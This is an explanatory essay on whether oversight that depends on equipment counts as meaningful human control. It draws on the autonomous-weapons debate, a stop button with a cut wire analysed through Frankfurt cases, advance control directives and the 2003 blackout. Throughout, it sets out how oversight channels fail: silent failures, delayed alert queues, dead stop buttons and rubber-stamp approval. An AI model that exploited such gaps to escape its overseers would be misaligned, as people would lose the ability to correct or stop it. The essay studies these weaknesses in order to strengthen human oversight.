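# Does human oversight count as meaningful control when it depends on working infrastructure?

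## What meaningful human control asks for, and the equipment it relies on

Meaningful human control is a standard for machines that can do serious harm. It requires people to have real and informed influence over what a machine does, rather than just stand by while it acts. Campaigners proposed it for weapons in 2013, and philosophers, engineers and lawyers have since applied it to cars, medical devices and software.

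People now exercise much of that influence through equipment. A drone crew may sit a continent away from its aircraft. A nurse watches heart monitors from a central station, and an office worker approves the requests of an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) from a list on a screen. Each of them depends on an oversight channel, the equipment and people through which an overseer sees what a system does and acts on it. The channel includes sensors, radio links, servers, displays and queues of requests, any of which can break, slow down, fill up or be attacked. Does a person who depends on such a channel have meaningful control, and if so, what happens to that control when part of the channel fails?

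### A phrase from the weapons debate

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate through *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper from Article 36, a British organisation that works to limit the harm weapons do. British ministers had told Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. But the Ministry of Defence had said in a 2011 doctrine note that only a small technical step separated an unmanned aircraft that reports targets to a supervisor from one that fires based on its own sensor data, and that an attack by the second kind could be entirely legal. Article 36 replied that "human control" meant little without a definition, and set three requirements for each individual attack. The operator must have adequate information about the target area, why an object was identified as a target, and the weapon's likely effects. A person must take a positive action to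 start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

The words "individual attack" mattered to Article 36 because, without them, one approval could cover a long series of strikes that each needed fresh thought. But people soon began to leave them out. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, observed that, as a result, some people used "meaningful human control" to mean control over a weapon system and others used it to mean control over particular functions of the system. Liu and Xu (2025) recount in *Human-controllable AI* that the phrase had become a central theme of the UN talks on autonomous weapons by 2014. It has since become a general principle for AI, but it still has no universally accepted definition.

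*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), a briefing for delegates to those talks, gives the most useful short statement of the idea. It derives the requirement from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer gives the cue, without clarity or awareness, does not exercise substantive control. Together, the premises require a human and a situation in which that person can act with clarity and awareness. Equipment can prevent the second requirement from being met.

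### What the overseer needs

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) is the best-known philosophical account of the concept. It gives two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that bear on the situation, and to the facts that would change those reasons. If children were at the target, the system would register them and the plan would change. Tracking therefore depends on what would happen if the facts were different. The two philosophers borrow this idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and illustrate it with a tennis match. A viewer sees Federer serve for the Wimbledon title, switches off and correctly concludes that he has won. But rain had interrupted play, and the BBC was showing the previous year's final. The viewer's belief is true and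 reasonable, but the viewer would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. Anyone who supervises a machine through a screen can end up in this position. If the picture freezes while the road is empty, it stays accurate only until something enters the road.

Tracing requires that at least one person who designs, deploys or operates the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will take responsibility for its use, and commanders who accept the responsibility but overrate the weapon. Nobody in this case meets both requirements, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control even if everyone involved is acting in good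 faith.

These conditions apply to a whole system of people and machines. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, look instead at the individual overseer, partly with an eye to the European AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. They treat "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms, take the purpose of oversight to be the reduction of risk, and set four conditions:

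- Causal power: the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- Self-control: the overseer can decide on any of the available actions and follow it through.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk.

On their account, the first three together are enough for moral responsibility. A fault in the equipment can therefore remove an overseer's responsibility as well as their control, regardless of their job description.

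Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) present a more practical framework, which came out of a 2025 research seminar, in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They divide oversight into monitoring and intervention, which correspond roughly to epistemic access and causal power. Monitoring succeeds only if the right information is available and the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. Intervention needs an overseer with the authority, skill and willingness to act. It also needs what they call intervention feasibility, meaning that an action must be available in the present circumstances, address the risk, and be worth the effort, cost and new dangers it brings. A stop command can be technically available but still infeasible, for instance because stopping would do more harm than continuing.

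### One stop command, link by link

In an invented example, a driverless tractor works a field at ten kilometres an hour while a supervisor in an office forty kilometres away watches it and nineteen others. A child walks into the row ahead. For the supervisor to stop the tractor, a camera must capture the child and the tractor's computer must flag an object it cannot classify. A modem must send the picture over the mobile network to a server, which places an alert in a queue for the supervisor's display. The supervisor must look at the alert, understand it and press stop. The command must then travel back through the server, network and modem to the brakes, and a message confirms that the tractor has stopped.

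Mud on the lens removes epistemic access. Tracking also fails, because no person or machine in the system now responds to the child. A dropped network connection has the same effect, but its severity depends on the display. If the screen goes blank, the supervisor knows that the field is out of sight and can telephone someone on the farm. If the screen keeps showing the last picture it received, the failure is silent. The supervisor does not notice it and so has no reason to telephone anyone.

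Even when every component works, the alert queue can prevent the supervisor from exercising control. At ten kilometres an hour the tractor covers about 2.8 metres a second, so it moves some 42 metres while an alert waits fifteen seconds behind others. When the supervisor sees the alert, the information is accurate but the event is already over. Epistemic access has come too late, and the supervisor has also lost causal power, because no command can now prevent the harm. Gaube and colleagues count delay among the things that degrade monitoring, along with information that is hidden or scattered across several systems.

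Other problems affect the supervisor rather than the equipment. A day of watching empty fields wears down the supervisor's attention until their mind wanders, which is a loss of self-control. Sterz and colleagues give the similar example of a fleet of autonomous vehicles so dull to oversee that a normal person cannot stay on task. An employer who pays by the number of alerts cleared puts the supervisor's fitting intentions at risk. A poorly trained supervisor may see the child's outline and mistake it for a fence post, which is again a loss of epistemic access.

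The stop command must then travel back to the tractor over the network. If it is lost in a dead spot, the supervisor has lost causal power, even though the button clicks and lights up as usual. Sterz and colleagues count malfunctioning stop buttons among "pseudo-options", means by which a person only seems to influence a system. The supervisor also loses causal power if the brakes fail. If only the confirmation is lost, the supervisor cannot tell whether the tractor has stopped, and so does not know whether to try something else.

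One modem carries both the supervisor's picture of the field and the supervisor's commands. This is a shared dependence, meaning that one fault disables two things that people may have counted on separately. A backup channel that uses the same mobile mast as the modem has the same weakness.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that operators have a duty to check, before they rely on a system, whether it will let them do what they ought to do. Their example is a pilot who works with automatic collision avoidance. Since no pilot can inspect everything, designers have a duty to make such checks possible. If neither the tractor's manual nor the supervisor's screen shows the modem's dead spots, responsibility for the accident lies with the people who left them out. In practice, those people may not be held responsible. Gaube and colleagues warn that organisations can shift blame for failures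 onto individual overseers, who held the responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

### Twenty seconds per target

Even when every link works, the person at the end may control very little. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had used an AI system named Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to the account carried by Longreads (2024), officers early in the war had sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists. They did not have to check thoroughly why it had chosen someone or examine the raw intelligence. One source said that they normally spent about twenty seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, enough to confirm that the target was male. A Lavender user quoted in The Guardian's *'The Machine Did It Coldly'* gave the same figure, described handling dozens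 of targets a day, and said they had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

Abraham's evidence is testimony from six unnamed intelligence officers, and Fortune (2024) could not verify their claims. The Conversation reported that the Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants and described Lavender as simply a database. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares the officers' account with the military's and finds them at least partly compatible. It argues that what matters is whether an analyst properly vets a target after the machine's initial screening and before the target goes to the strike team.

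If the officers' account is right, the equipment worked. The officers had causal power, since they could have withheld approval, and each bombing began with the positive human action that Article 36 had demanded. But they lacked epistemic access, because in twenty seconds, checking only the target's sex, they could not learn why that person was on the list. Article 36 had demanded that information as well. Roff and Moyes's second premise closely describes this situation.

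Faster targeting software makes the problem more pressing. In the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built and which runs Anthropic's model Claude, helped to generate and rank targets. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, argues that Western militaries cannot keep their present form of oversight at that speed and should redesign it rather than give it up. Witnesses at a congressional hearing that September warned that human approval may not be enough for control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Oversight can also weaken outside war. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, a study drawing on fourteen expert interviews, found that operators review the output of AI agents less critically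 as the agents prove useful. A working channel is therefore necessary for remote control, at least the kind that depends on someone stepping in, but far from sufficient.

### Three answers

What, then, should one say of an overseer who is alert, informed and well-intentioned, and whose equipment may fail?

One answer is that control exists while the channel works and ends when it stops. This fits the view, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven attribute to the scholars Mary Ellen O'Connell and Peter Asaro, that a human operator must take a "near-time decision" to begin each attack. A remote operator needs a live link to make such a decision. The answer is simple and hard to manipulate, but it can mislead if we measure control by the share of time the link works. Suppose a link works for 99.9 per cent of the year and is down for just under nine hours. Suppose also that human intervention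 is needed ten times that year, and that four of those occasions fall within the nine hours because the same storm causes both the outage and the emergencies. The overseer then has control for nearly the whole year, but the link's availability when needed, meaning the share of those ten occasions on which it works, is only 60 per cent.

Others hold that advance control is enough, meaning limits that people set before operation, such as a chosen target, an area, a time limit or a set of permissions. Such control needs no live link. Mark Roorda has argued that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures keep meaningful control even if no human takes part in the attack itself. Existing practice gives this view some support. Summers notes that automated air defences complete engagements without human intervention, though only within a narrow envelope and against parameters that a person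 has set. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control does not require closeness in space or time, but they doubt that commanders can in practice make all the judgements the procedures require. They cite a list of these judgements by the former war-crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, which includes whether the commander's staff could deactivate the weapon immediately and whether an enemy could take it over. Even a plan made in advance may therefore depend on a communications channel. Article 36 had rejected advance control as sufficient from the start, on the ground that someone always sets some parameters of a mission and that this alone is "clearly not sufficient human control". This objection is strong for long missions over wide areas, but much weaker for a ship's anti-missile gun that a crew switches on for a few minutes over open sea.

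The most demanding answer is that an overseer has meaningful control only if that control survives degraded conditions, meaning the foreseeable states in which the channel is slow, overloaded, attacked, partly broken or gone. Roff and Moyes suggest this view when they start from the certainty that all tools break and ask for "graceful degradation" in case of malfunction. They do not require a person at the controls at every moment, since another system or process may intervene in time where a machine works faster than people can. Advance control can therefore help meet this standard, as when a weapon's time limit expires on schedule although the radio is dead. The standard is difficult to apply because almost any failure looks foreseeable afterwards, and because it can mean paying for backups that may never be used.

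The answers already part company over a stop button whose wire someone has cut, on a day when nobody needs to press it. In real incidents and devices, much depends on particulars, and the same questions help to bring them out:

1. What did the human rely on? The list runs from the sensor to the brakes, and includes electric power and the people who pass requests along.
2. What failed, or could fail? A shared dependence deserves special attention, because it can take out a system together with its oversight, or a main channel together with its backup.
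3. Did anyone notice? An overseer who knows that the channel is down can look for another way to act.
4. What did the machine do next? Its loss-of-contact rule, the behaviour its designers chose for when it can no longer reach its overseer, may have been to stop, to continue or to return.
5. Did local control exist? A person on the spot may have had a way to take over or stop the system without the network.
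6. What did stopping cost? The tractor has a safe state, a condition in which people can leave it without serious harm, and a needless halt costs the farm an hour's work. An aircraft in mid-flight has none until it lands.

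## A stop button with a cut wire: does control need to work when nobody uses it?

Anna and Ben work in the control room of a factory. Each watches live video of one of two identical robotic arms that stack crates, and each has a red button that stops the arm they are watching. Over the weekend, a forklift cut the wire behind Ben's button, but nobody noticed because the button still clicks and its lamp still lights. On Monday, both operators stay alert for eight hours, ready to press stop at once if someone walks into their arm's path. Nobody does, and both arms work correctly all day, so neither operator presses the button.

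Anna had control of her arm. Monday's events were the same for both of them, so whether Ben had control of his depends on whether it matters what would have happened if he had pressed the stop button. Philosophers have argued over a closely related question for more than fifty years in the debate on free will and moral responsibility.

### Why Ben may have had control

Many people accept that a person is morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) connects this principle with everyday excuses such as "I had no choice". Frankfurt argued in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) that the principle is false. In his example, Black wants Jones to do a certain thing and can tell what Jones is about to decide. If Jones is about to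 decide against it, Black will force him to decide in favor. But Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing.

Fischer (1982), in *Responsibility and Control*, makes the story more concrete. Black is now a neurosurgeon who has secretly put a device in Jones's brain. If Jones is inclined to vote for Carter, a computer will use the device to make him choose and vote for Reagan. Jones votes for Reagan for reasons of his own, and the computer never intervenes. He could not have voted for Carter, yet he seems as responsible for his vote as anyone else.

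Frankfurt's explanation is that the obstacle played no part in what Jones did. Without it, Jones would have done the same thing for the same reasons. Frankfurt adds that a machine or even natural forces could take Black's place, so a crushed cable should count as such an obstacle too. If Ben's wire had been intact on Monday, he would still have left the arm running because nobody was in danger. He is as responsible for that decision as Anna is for hers.

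In *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* (1997), Fischer connects this kind of responsibility with control. He imagines a driver who turns right in a car whose steering responds normally. Unknown to the driver, a fault would have sent the car right even if he had tried to go another way. The driver has guidance control because he steers the car to the right himself, but he lacks regulative control, the power to make it go elsewhere. Fischer holds that responsibility requires only guidance control, a view he and Mark Ravizza developed in a 1998 book.

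Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their account of meaningful human control, including the tracking condition, on guidance control, so at first sight Ben should count as in control under their account.

### Steering and standing by

The driver, however, acts on the car, while Ben's job is to leave the arm alone and stand ready to stop it. Holding him responsible for the arm's continuing to run would mean holding him responsible for an omission, and Fischer's examples of omissions count against doing so.

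In one of them, John sees a child struggling in the sea. He believes he could easily save the child but cannot be bothered to try. He does not know that sharks would have eaten him on the way. Fischer concludes that John is responsible for not trying, but not for failing to save the child. In a similar example from the philosopher Alison McIntyre, a forest ranger is too lazy to light a backfire, which would burn the timber in a wildfire's path. Unknown to the ranger, the petrol has leaked out of the truck and the matches are in a puddle. The ranger could not have stopped the wildfire, and so is not responsible for failing to stop it.

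Fischer explains these verdicts with a two-step test. First, the person's failure to move must come from their own way of deciding, which must be able to respond to reasons. This means that in at least one situation where they had a reason to move, they would decide in the same way and move for that reason. They must also recognise reasons in a reasonably coherent pattern. Second, the outcome must be sensitive to the failure to move, so that a different movement would have led to a different outcome.

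The ranger and Ben both pass the first step and fail the second. Ben had guidance control over his hand but not over the arm. If a colleague had walked towards the arm, Ben would have had a reason to press the button and would have pressed it, but the arm would have kept moving.

Neither Ben nor the driver could have changed the outcome, but Fischer's test treats them differently because it holds fixed the process that actually led to the outcome and sets aside interventions that never occurred. The car turned right because its steering carried the driver's movement to the wheels, and the fault never came into play. The wire between Ben's button and the arm was cut all day Monday, so the test does not set the cut aside, just as it does not set aside the water around the ranger's matches. A hidden fault can therefore leave control intact when a person is actively steering but remove it when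 the person's only role is to step in. People who supervise automated machines mostly have the second role.

Di Nucci's *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt* quotes a later paper by Frankfurt, from 1978, in which a driver coasts downhill, satisfied with the car's speed and direction, and never touches the controls. Frankfurt says the driver still guides the car, because he "was prepared to intervene if necessary" and was in a position to do so more or less effectively. Anna meets both conditions, while Ben was prepared to intervene but not in a position to.

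Di Nucci argues that this view of action undermines the 1969 example. If Black took over Jones's brain, Jones would no longer guide what his body did. The action would be Black's, just as we blame a policeman for a blow and not his baton. Jones would therefore perform the action only if Black did not take over, and the example would no longer show a man who could not have avoided acting as he did.

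*Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* holds that anyone persuaded by the example has fallen for a bad argument. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* sets out a common reply to the example, which is that Black's device needs some early sign of what Jones will decide, and Jones could have given a different sign, so he still had a slight alternative.

Ben had a slight alternative of this kind, since he could have pressed the dead button, but that would not have helped a colleague in the arm's path. Fischer made a similar point in a 1982 paper against Peter van Inwagen, who had argued that a vote forced by the computer would be a different event from the vote Jones cast. Fischer replied that the possibility of a different event is not the same as the ability to deliberately do otherwise, and an overseer needs that ability.

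### Protection on a quiet day

Sterz and colleagues' causal-power condition leads to the same verdict more directly, because a power can be present or missing while nobody tries to use it. An empty fire extinguisher lacks the power to put out a fire even if the building never burns, and Ben's button likewise lacks the power to stop the system whether or not he presses it.

The philosopher Philip Pettit offers a reason to care about a power that nobody needed. He argues that a slave whose kindly master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. In his 2015 book *The Robust Demands of the Good*, he extends this idea to goods such as friendship. Someone who helps you only when it is convenient is not a true friend, even if it always happens to be convenient. Such goods require that people would receive certain benefits in a range of possible circumstances,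 including many that never arise.

Safety from a machine is plausibly a good of this kind. Ben's colleagues were unharmed on Monday only because none of them walked into the arm's path. Anna's colleagues were lucky too, but they were also protected. Ben's arm also fails the tracking condition, because it would not have responded to a person in its way. Although the tracking account starts from guidance control, it should therefore imply that Ben lacked control, unless the arm had some other way to detect people and stop.

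The strongest arguments that Ben had meaningful control concern his responsibility for his own conduct. He supervised as well as Anna did and deserves the same credit. If he had seen a colleague in danger and lazily done nothing, he would have been to blame for not trying, as the ranger was. But none of this gave him power over the arm. People want meaningful control over dangerous machines partly to prevent harm, so Ben did not have it.

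### When Ben knows, and when the arm stops by itself

Frankfurt proposed replacing the old principle with a narrower one, under which people are not responsible for an action if they did it only because they could not have done otherwise. Suppose someone tells Ben about the cut before his shift. If he leaves the button alone because nobody is in danger, knowing about the cut does not change his responsibility. But if he sees a colleague in danger and leaves the button alone only because he knows it won't work, he has an excuse for not pressing it.

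Fischer illustrates the difference with two drug addicts, both content to be addicted. One takes the drug because he believes he couldn't resist it. The other takes it because he wants it and never considers whether he could resist. On Frankfurt's theory, only the second is responsible.

Because Ben knows the button does not work, he can also shout a warning over the loudspeaker, switch off the power to the building or refuse to start the arm. Refusing matters most, because he can do it before anyone is in danger. If he starts the arm anyway, he is responsible for running a machine that he knew he could not stop with the button.

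If the factory had wired the button so that the arm moved only while current flowed through the button's circuit, either pressing the button or cutting the cable would have stopped the arm. Engineers commonly wire emergency stops this way. The forklift would have halted the arm at the weekend, and Ben's uneventful Monday could not have happened. Ben would still have lost the ability to run the arm until someone repaired the cable, but his colleagues would have stayed protected.

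This design can still fail if the forklift squashes two wires together without cutting them, because current may then bypass the button and pressing it does nothing. Engineers therefore often add a second circuit and compare the two. The design also requires that stopping be safe. An arm can usually halt between crates, but a ventilator that halted whenever a wire broke could kill its patient.

### Orders written in advance

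In a third version of the case, the engineers have bolted the arm to the floor, limited its reach to two metres and built a fence around it. A timer switches the arm off at six. These limits are a form of advance control, and they protect people outside the fence whether or not Ben's button works.

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes that commanders sign an "advance control directive" for weapons and other autonomous systems that are out of contact, or that act too fast or too slowly for people to follow. Devitt models this on the advance care directives in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer decide for themselves.

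Before signing the directive, the commander would simulate possible scenarios with lawyers, technical specialists and people with operational experience. The simulation would slow down a cyber defence and speed up a long underwater patrol so people could judge both at a human pace. The directive would describe the system and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can operate in, the missions it may carry out, and who is responsible for what. Once deployed, the system would compare its sensor data with the scenarios in the directive and act as the directive prescribes. It would record its actions and send the record to the commander when contact resumed. Devitt's less controversial examples include a robot that enters a tunnel to help rescue miners.

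The proposal has an advantage over a live link, in that a commander who has spent days in simulation may understand a decision far better than an officer who approves a target in twenty seconds. But Devitt acknowledges that the medical model has a poor record. Much evidence indicates that advance care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and it is very hard to discuss every combination of illness and treatment in enough depth beforehand.

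Devitt answers that people can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that it cannot change its mind about the agreement. This helps, but an advance care directive guides relatives and doctors at the bedside, who may realise that the patient never imagined the present situation. The machine's position is worse because, when it is out of contact, nobody is beside it to notice that people never imagined its situation.

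Circumstances will sometimes arise that the planners did not foresee. Devitt quotes the military theorist Clausewitz, who warned that no model of war can support a commander at all times, and the Prussian general Moltke, who wrote that no plan of operations extends with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. The machine could stop or withdraw whenever no scenario fits. Devitt's outline of a directive has entries for safety procedures and damaged equipment, but none for this situation.

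Such a rule would also work only if the machine could tell when no scenario fitted. Devitt gives the example of a ground vehicle that reports 95 per cent confidence that an enemy truck is ahead. The enemy may have set up cardboard wheels to fool it, or fog may make every vehicle look like a truck. The figure measures how well the image fits the vehicle's model, which may be wrong about the world. Devitt notes that researchers have compared making an AI system aware of its own unreliability to a cognitive science problem that may be impossible to compute.

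Some limits hold regardless of what the machine recognises. Wood (2026), a defender of advance control, points out that a weapon carrying a single grenade cannot bring down a multi-storey building, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. An order to attack only tanks works only if the weapon identifies tanks correctly. In the factory, the fence keeps passers-by away from the arm even if the camera fails, whereas a rule that the arm must stop when the camera detects a person depends on the camera working.

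Advance control is therefore most convincing when its outer limits are physical and people could tolerate the worst the machine might do within them. This control also belongs to whoever set the limits. In this version of the case, the engineers control where the arm can reach, but Ben still cannot stop it if a cleaner climbs over the fence.

### Everything depends on something

A sceptic may object that Anna's position is much like Ben's. Her button depends on a wire, a relay and the electricity supply, and she depends on her nerves and a beating heart. Any of these could fail just before she pressed the button. If depending on things that can fail rules out control, nobody has ever controlled anything.

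Several of Wood's examples support this objection. It would be odd to say that a soldier loses control of a rifle whenever wind could push the bullet off course. A soldier who throws a grenade cannot know exactly how its blast will spread. Someone who can set an office thermostat only early in the morning still controls it for the rest of the day. Wood argues that almost every action risks outcomes outside the person's direct control, so control over a tool cannot require control over every effect of using it.

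This is a good argument against demanding equipment that can never fail, but it does not help Ben, because his wire had already failed, whereas Anna's worked. Wood also requires competence, meaning that users know a system well enough to reasonably foresee its effects and set suitable limits. A trained soldier allows for the wind, but Ben could not allow for the cut because he did not know about it.

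The objection does raise a harder question about Anna. Her wire ran through the same factory, and the same forklift could have cut it. Which possible failures should count against her control, even if they never happen? A reasonable answer is to count foreseeable failures but not remote ones. Di Nucci remarks that the Earth might have imploded just before Jones pulled the trigger, preventing him from killing someone, but that this possibility is irrelevant to his responsibility. A meteorite that might hit Anna's control room is similarly irrelevant to her control. But a forklift hitting an exposed cable is foreseeable. Factory managers know that such accidents happen, and they can run the cable overhead, change the wiring or have operators test their buttons before every shift.

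This rule also applies to the operator's body. Railway engineers long ago fitted trains with a handle that applies the brakes when the driver lets go, because drivers sometimes collapse. Whether a failure is remote also depends on who is planning for it. Suppose an operator collapses in one shift out of a million. Anna, who works 250 shifts a year, could expect this to happen once in 4,000 years and may reasonably ignore it. A company with a thousand operators like her should expect it about once every four years, and may therefore have a duty to prepare for it.

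### Which standards can anyone meet?

Wood's main argument, published in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*, is that some readings of meaningful human control would in effect ban weapons that select and attack targets without live human input. Article 36 and the campaign group Human Rights Watch have argued that a person must directly control every individual attack, and no such weapon could meet that requirement. The same reading would prohibit anti-missile defences that militaries have used for decades. It might even prohibit weapons that scatter several warheads, since each warhead's strike could count as an individual attack.

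A standard is not mistaken just because it amounts to a ban. Wood acknowledges that these groups openly call for one, and quotes Human Rights Watch as saying that only a ban can guarantee meaningful control. The argument from existing defences is stronger, because many people who worry about autonomous weapons accept a ship's automatic defence against missiles. They need a reading of meaningful control that distinguishes that defence from the weapons that worry them.

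Wood also rejects part of the tracking account. In one example, a smart thermostat cools an office because its owner is wearing a thick sweater, even though a visiting colleague has a medical condition that makes the cold dangerous. The thermostat does not respond to the owner's moral reason to keep the room warm. Wood says the owner still controls it and has forgotten the colleague. The example shows that people can control a device and use it badly, but it is less clear that such control is meaningful, since the colleague falls ill.

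Wood thinks militaries can meet the reading that concerns the "policy loop", the philosopher Sean Welsh's term for setting the rules that a weapon follows. The weapon carries out those rules in the "firing loop". The people who deploy a weapon choose its equipment, the time and place of its use, and the conditions for an attack. If its sensors cannot tell tanks from bulldozers, its users can keep it away from farmland or use it only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. A weapon used this way extends its user's will, whereas people who defer to a targeting program's recommendations surrender their will to it, even if they approve every strike.

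Wood's argument assumes that militaries act in good faith, that the weapon does not keep learning in the field, and that the limits hold. Wood says that a weapon programmed to deactivate itself an hour after launch will presumably do so, "absent some mechanical malfunction". But a timer can fail, like a wire, and nobody may be able to reach the weapon when it does. A military that relies on a timer instead of a radio link therefore needs to know how often the timer fails and what the weapon will do when that happens.

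## Control rooms that lost their own tools: the 2003 blackout and the 2021 Facebook outage

Operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, spent much of the afternoon of 14 August 2003 in a position similar to Ben's in the fictional case of the cut wire. Their controls worked, but the alarm software that should have alerted them when to use those controls had failed without their knowledge. By 4:15 p.m., tens of millions of people in the United States and Canada had no electricity.

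### Eighty-eight minutes without alarms

A grid control room receives more measurements than anyone can follow, so software compares them with set limits and sounds an alarm when something goes wrong. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), FirstEnergy's last valid alarm arrived at 2:14 p.m. The alarm program then stalled while processing a single event, and new data piled up until they overflowed the memory set aside for them. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) reported that the fault was in software compiled from four million lines of code.

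When FirstEnergy's main server failed at 2:41, a backup server automatically took over its programs, including the alarm program, which was still stalled. The backup failed thirteen minutes later. Both failures sent automatic pages to the company's IT staff, who restarted the main server at 3:08. The start-up checks showed every program running, so the staff thought they had fixed the problem, but the alarm program was running and still frozen. The IT staff did not check with the control room that alarms were arriving, and the operators did not know that anything was missing.

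Meanwhile three high-voltage lines failed, at 3:05, 3:32 and 3:41. All were carrying less than their emergency limits, but each touched a tree that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines.

People outside the control room noticed signs of trouble. American Electric Power, a neighbouring utility, called FirstEnergy at 2:32 to report that a line the two companies shared had briefly disconnected, and called again at 3:19 to confirm it. FirstEnergy's operator replied that he had no alarms and so saw no problem. American Electric Power then treated some of its own evidence as a "fluke". At about 3:35 an operator at the Perry nuclear plant said "I know something ain't right" when reporting erratic readings.

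At 3:42, 88 minutes after the last alarm, a FirstEnergy operator told the IT staff, "Nothing seems to be updating on the computers." This is the first firm evidence that anyone in the control room understood that the tools had failed. One operator's log mentions the loss of alarms at 2:14, but the investigators could not tell whether he wrote the entry then or later, and found no sign that he had told his colleagues.

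Some 24 minutes remained before the failures began to spread too fast for people to stop them. That happened just before 4:06, when a fourth high-voltage line, Sammis-Star, disconnected under the extra load. Relays, the automatic switches that protect lines from short circuits, responded to heavy power flows as if they were short circuits and cut off one line after another. By 4:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. The blackout affected an area with about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario. Parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the cost there range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

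### What working alarms would have changed

With working alarms, the operators would have learned of the first line failure at 3:05. Industry rules gave them 30 minutes to rearrange the system so that it could survive another failure. The next line failed after 26 minutes, so they might not have finished in time even if they had followed the rules. But they would have known they were in trouble, and could have warned neighbouring companies and begun to cut demand.

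Load-shedding means deliberately disconnecting some customers to keep the power on for the rest. The task force concluded that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis-Star line failed could have averted the blackout. That is about 2.4 per cent of the 61,800 megawatts the region eventually lost. The necessary cut grew during the afternoon. According to the investigators' modelling, disconnecting 500 to 1,000 megawatts before 3:41 would have kept Sammis-Star in service.

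It is less clear that FirstEnergy could have carried out the cut. It had few switches for disconnecting customers remotely and otherwise planned to send out crews. Its operators had no simulator training and had never experienced a major disturbance. Even after they recognised the problem at around 3:45, they did not declare an emergency or begin to shed load. Alarms would have given them epistemic access, but they had less causal power than their control panels suggested.

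NERC writes North America's grid standards. Its *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the disaster to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations, and rejects explanations such as "the alarm processor failed". This is fair to the extent that people chose not to trim the trees, train the operators or test the alarms after the restart. But managers and support staff made most of those choices, and an operator at the desk at 3:10 had little chance to correct them.

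Some utilities in the Northeast, Ontario and the West had equipment that automatically disconnects customers when the voltage falls too low, but FirstEnergy had none in the Cleveland-Akron area. Such equipment does not need an informed operator. It is still a form of human control, since engineers decide beforehand who will lose power and under what conditions.

### Why a quiet screen is worse than a black one

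If the operators' screens had gone black at 2:14, the afternoon would still have been difficult, but it would probably have gone better because they would have known something was wrong. Most of FirstEnergy's control system still collected accurate measurements and could carry commands. The task force points out that operators who knew about the alarm failure could have checked the displays by hand repeatedly. This would have been slow, especially because the loss of both servers at times stretched the normal screen refresh from one to three seconds to as long as 59.

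They would also have had more reason to believe their callers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a line failure sets off an alarm 99 times in 100 and that there are no false alarms. After a worrying phone call, an operator thinks a line is as likely to have failed as not, then checks the screen and sees no alarm. If the alarms work, the chance that the line has failed drops from 50 per cent to about 1 per cent. If the alarms are dead, the chance stays at 50 per cent because the blank screen is no evidence either way. An operator who does not know that the alarms are dead will put the chance at 1 per cent and dismiss the call.

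A silent failure therefore withholds information and also gives people false reassurance, which they use to reject true information from elsewhere. FirstEnergy's operators had reason to doubt the first caller, because they wrongly believed their alarms were working. That doubt became harder to justify as more calls came in. Several independent callers are unlikely to be wrong in the same way, so the operators should have begun to doubt the alarms instead.

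Paper charts in the control room were another clue. Their pens normally traced changing values such as the load on the system. When the servers failed, the paper kept moving but the pens drew flat lines at the last valid measurement. The investigators found no indication that any operator noticed or reported the flat lines.

Engineers can make such failures visible by having a system send a regular signal, often called a heartbeat, and raising a warning when it stops. An emergency stop whose circuit always carries current works on the same principle, except that a break in the circuit halts the machine. A missed heartbeat shouldn't cut off a region's electricity, so on a grid it should alert people instead. FirstEnergy's system had no such warning, although the failure was foreseeable. The alarms had failed before, and one employee told investigators that this was not unusual.

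### Working most of the time, but not when needed

Companies often measure the reliability of equipment by the share of the year it works. For oversight, how often it works when needed is the more useful figure, and the two can differ enormously.

A hypothetical display that works 99.9 per cent of the year is down for 8.76 of its 8,760 hours. If 4 of those hours of downtime fall within the year's 10 hours of emergency, the display works during only 60 per cent of emergency hours.

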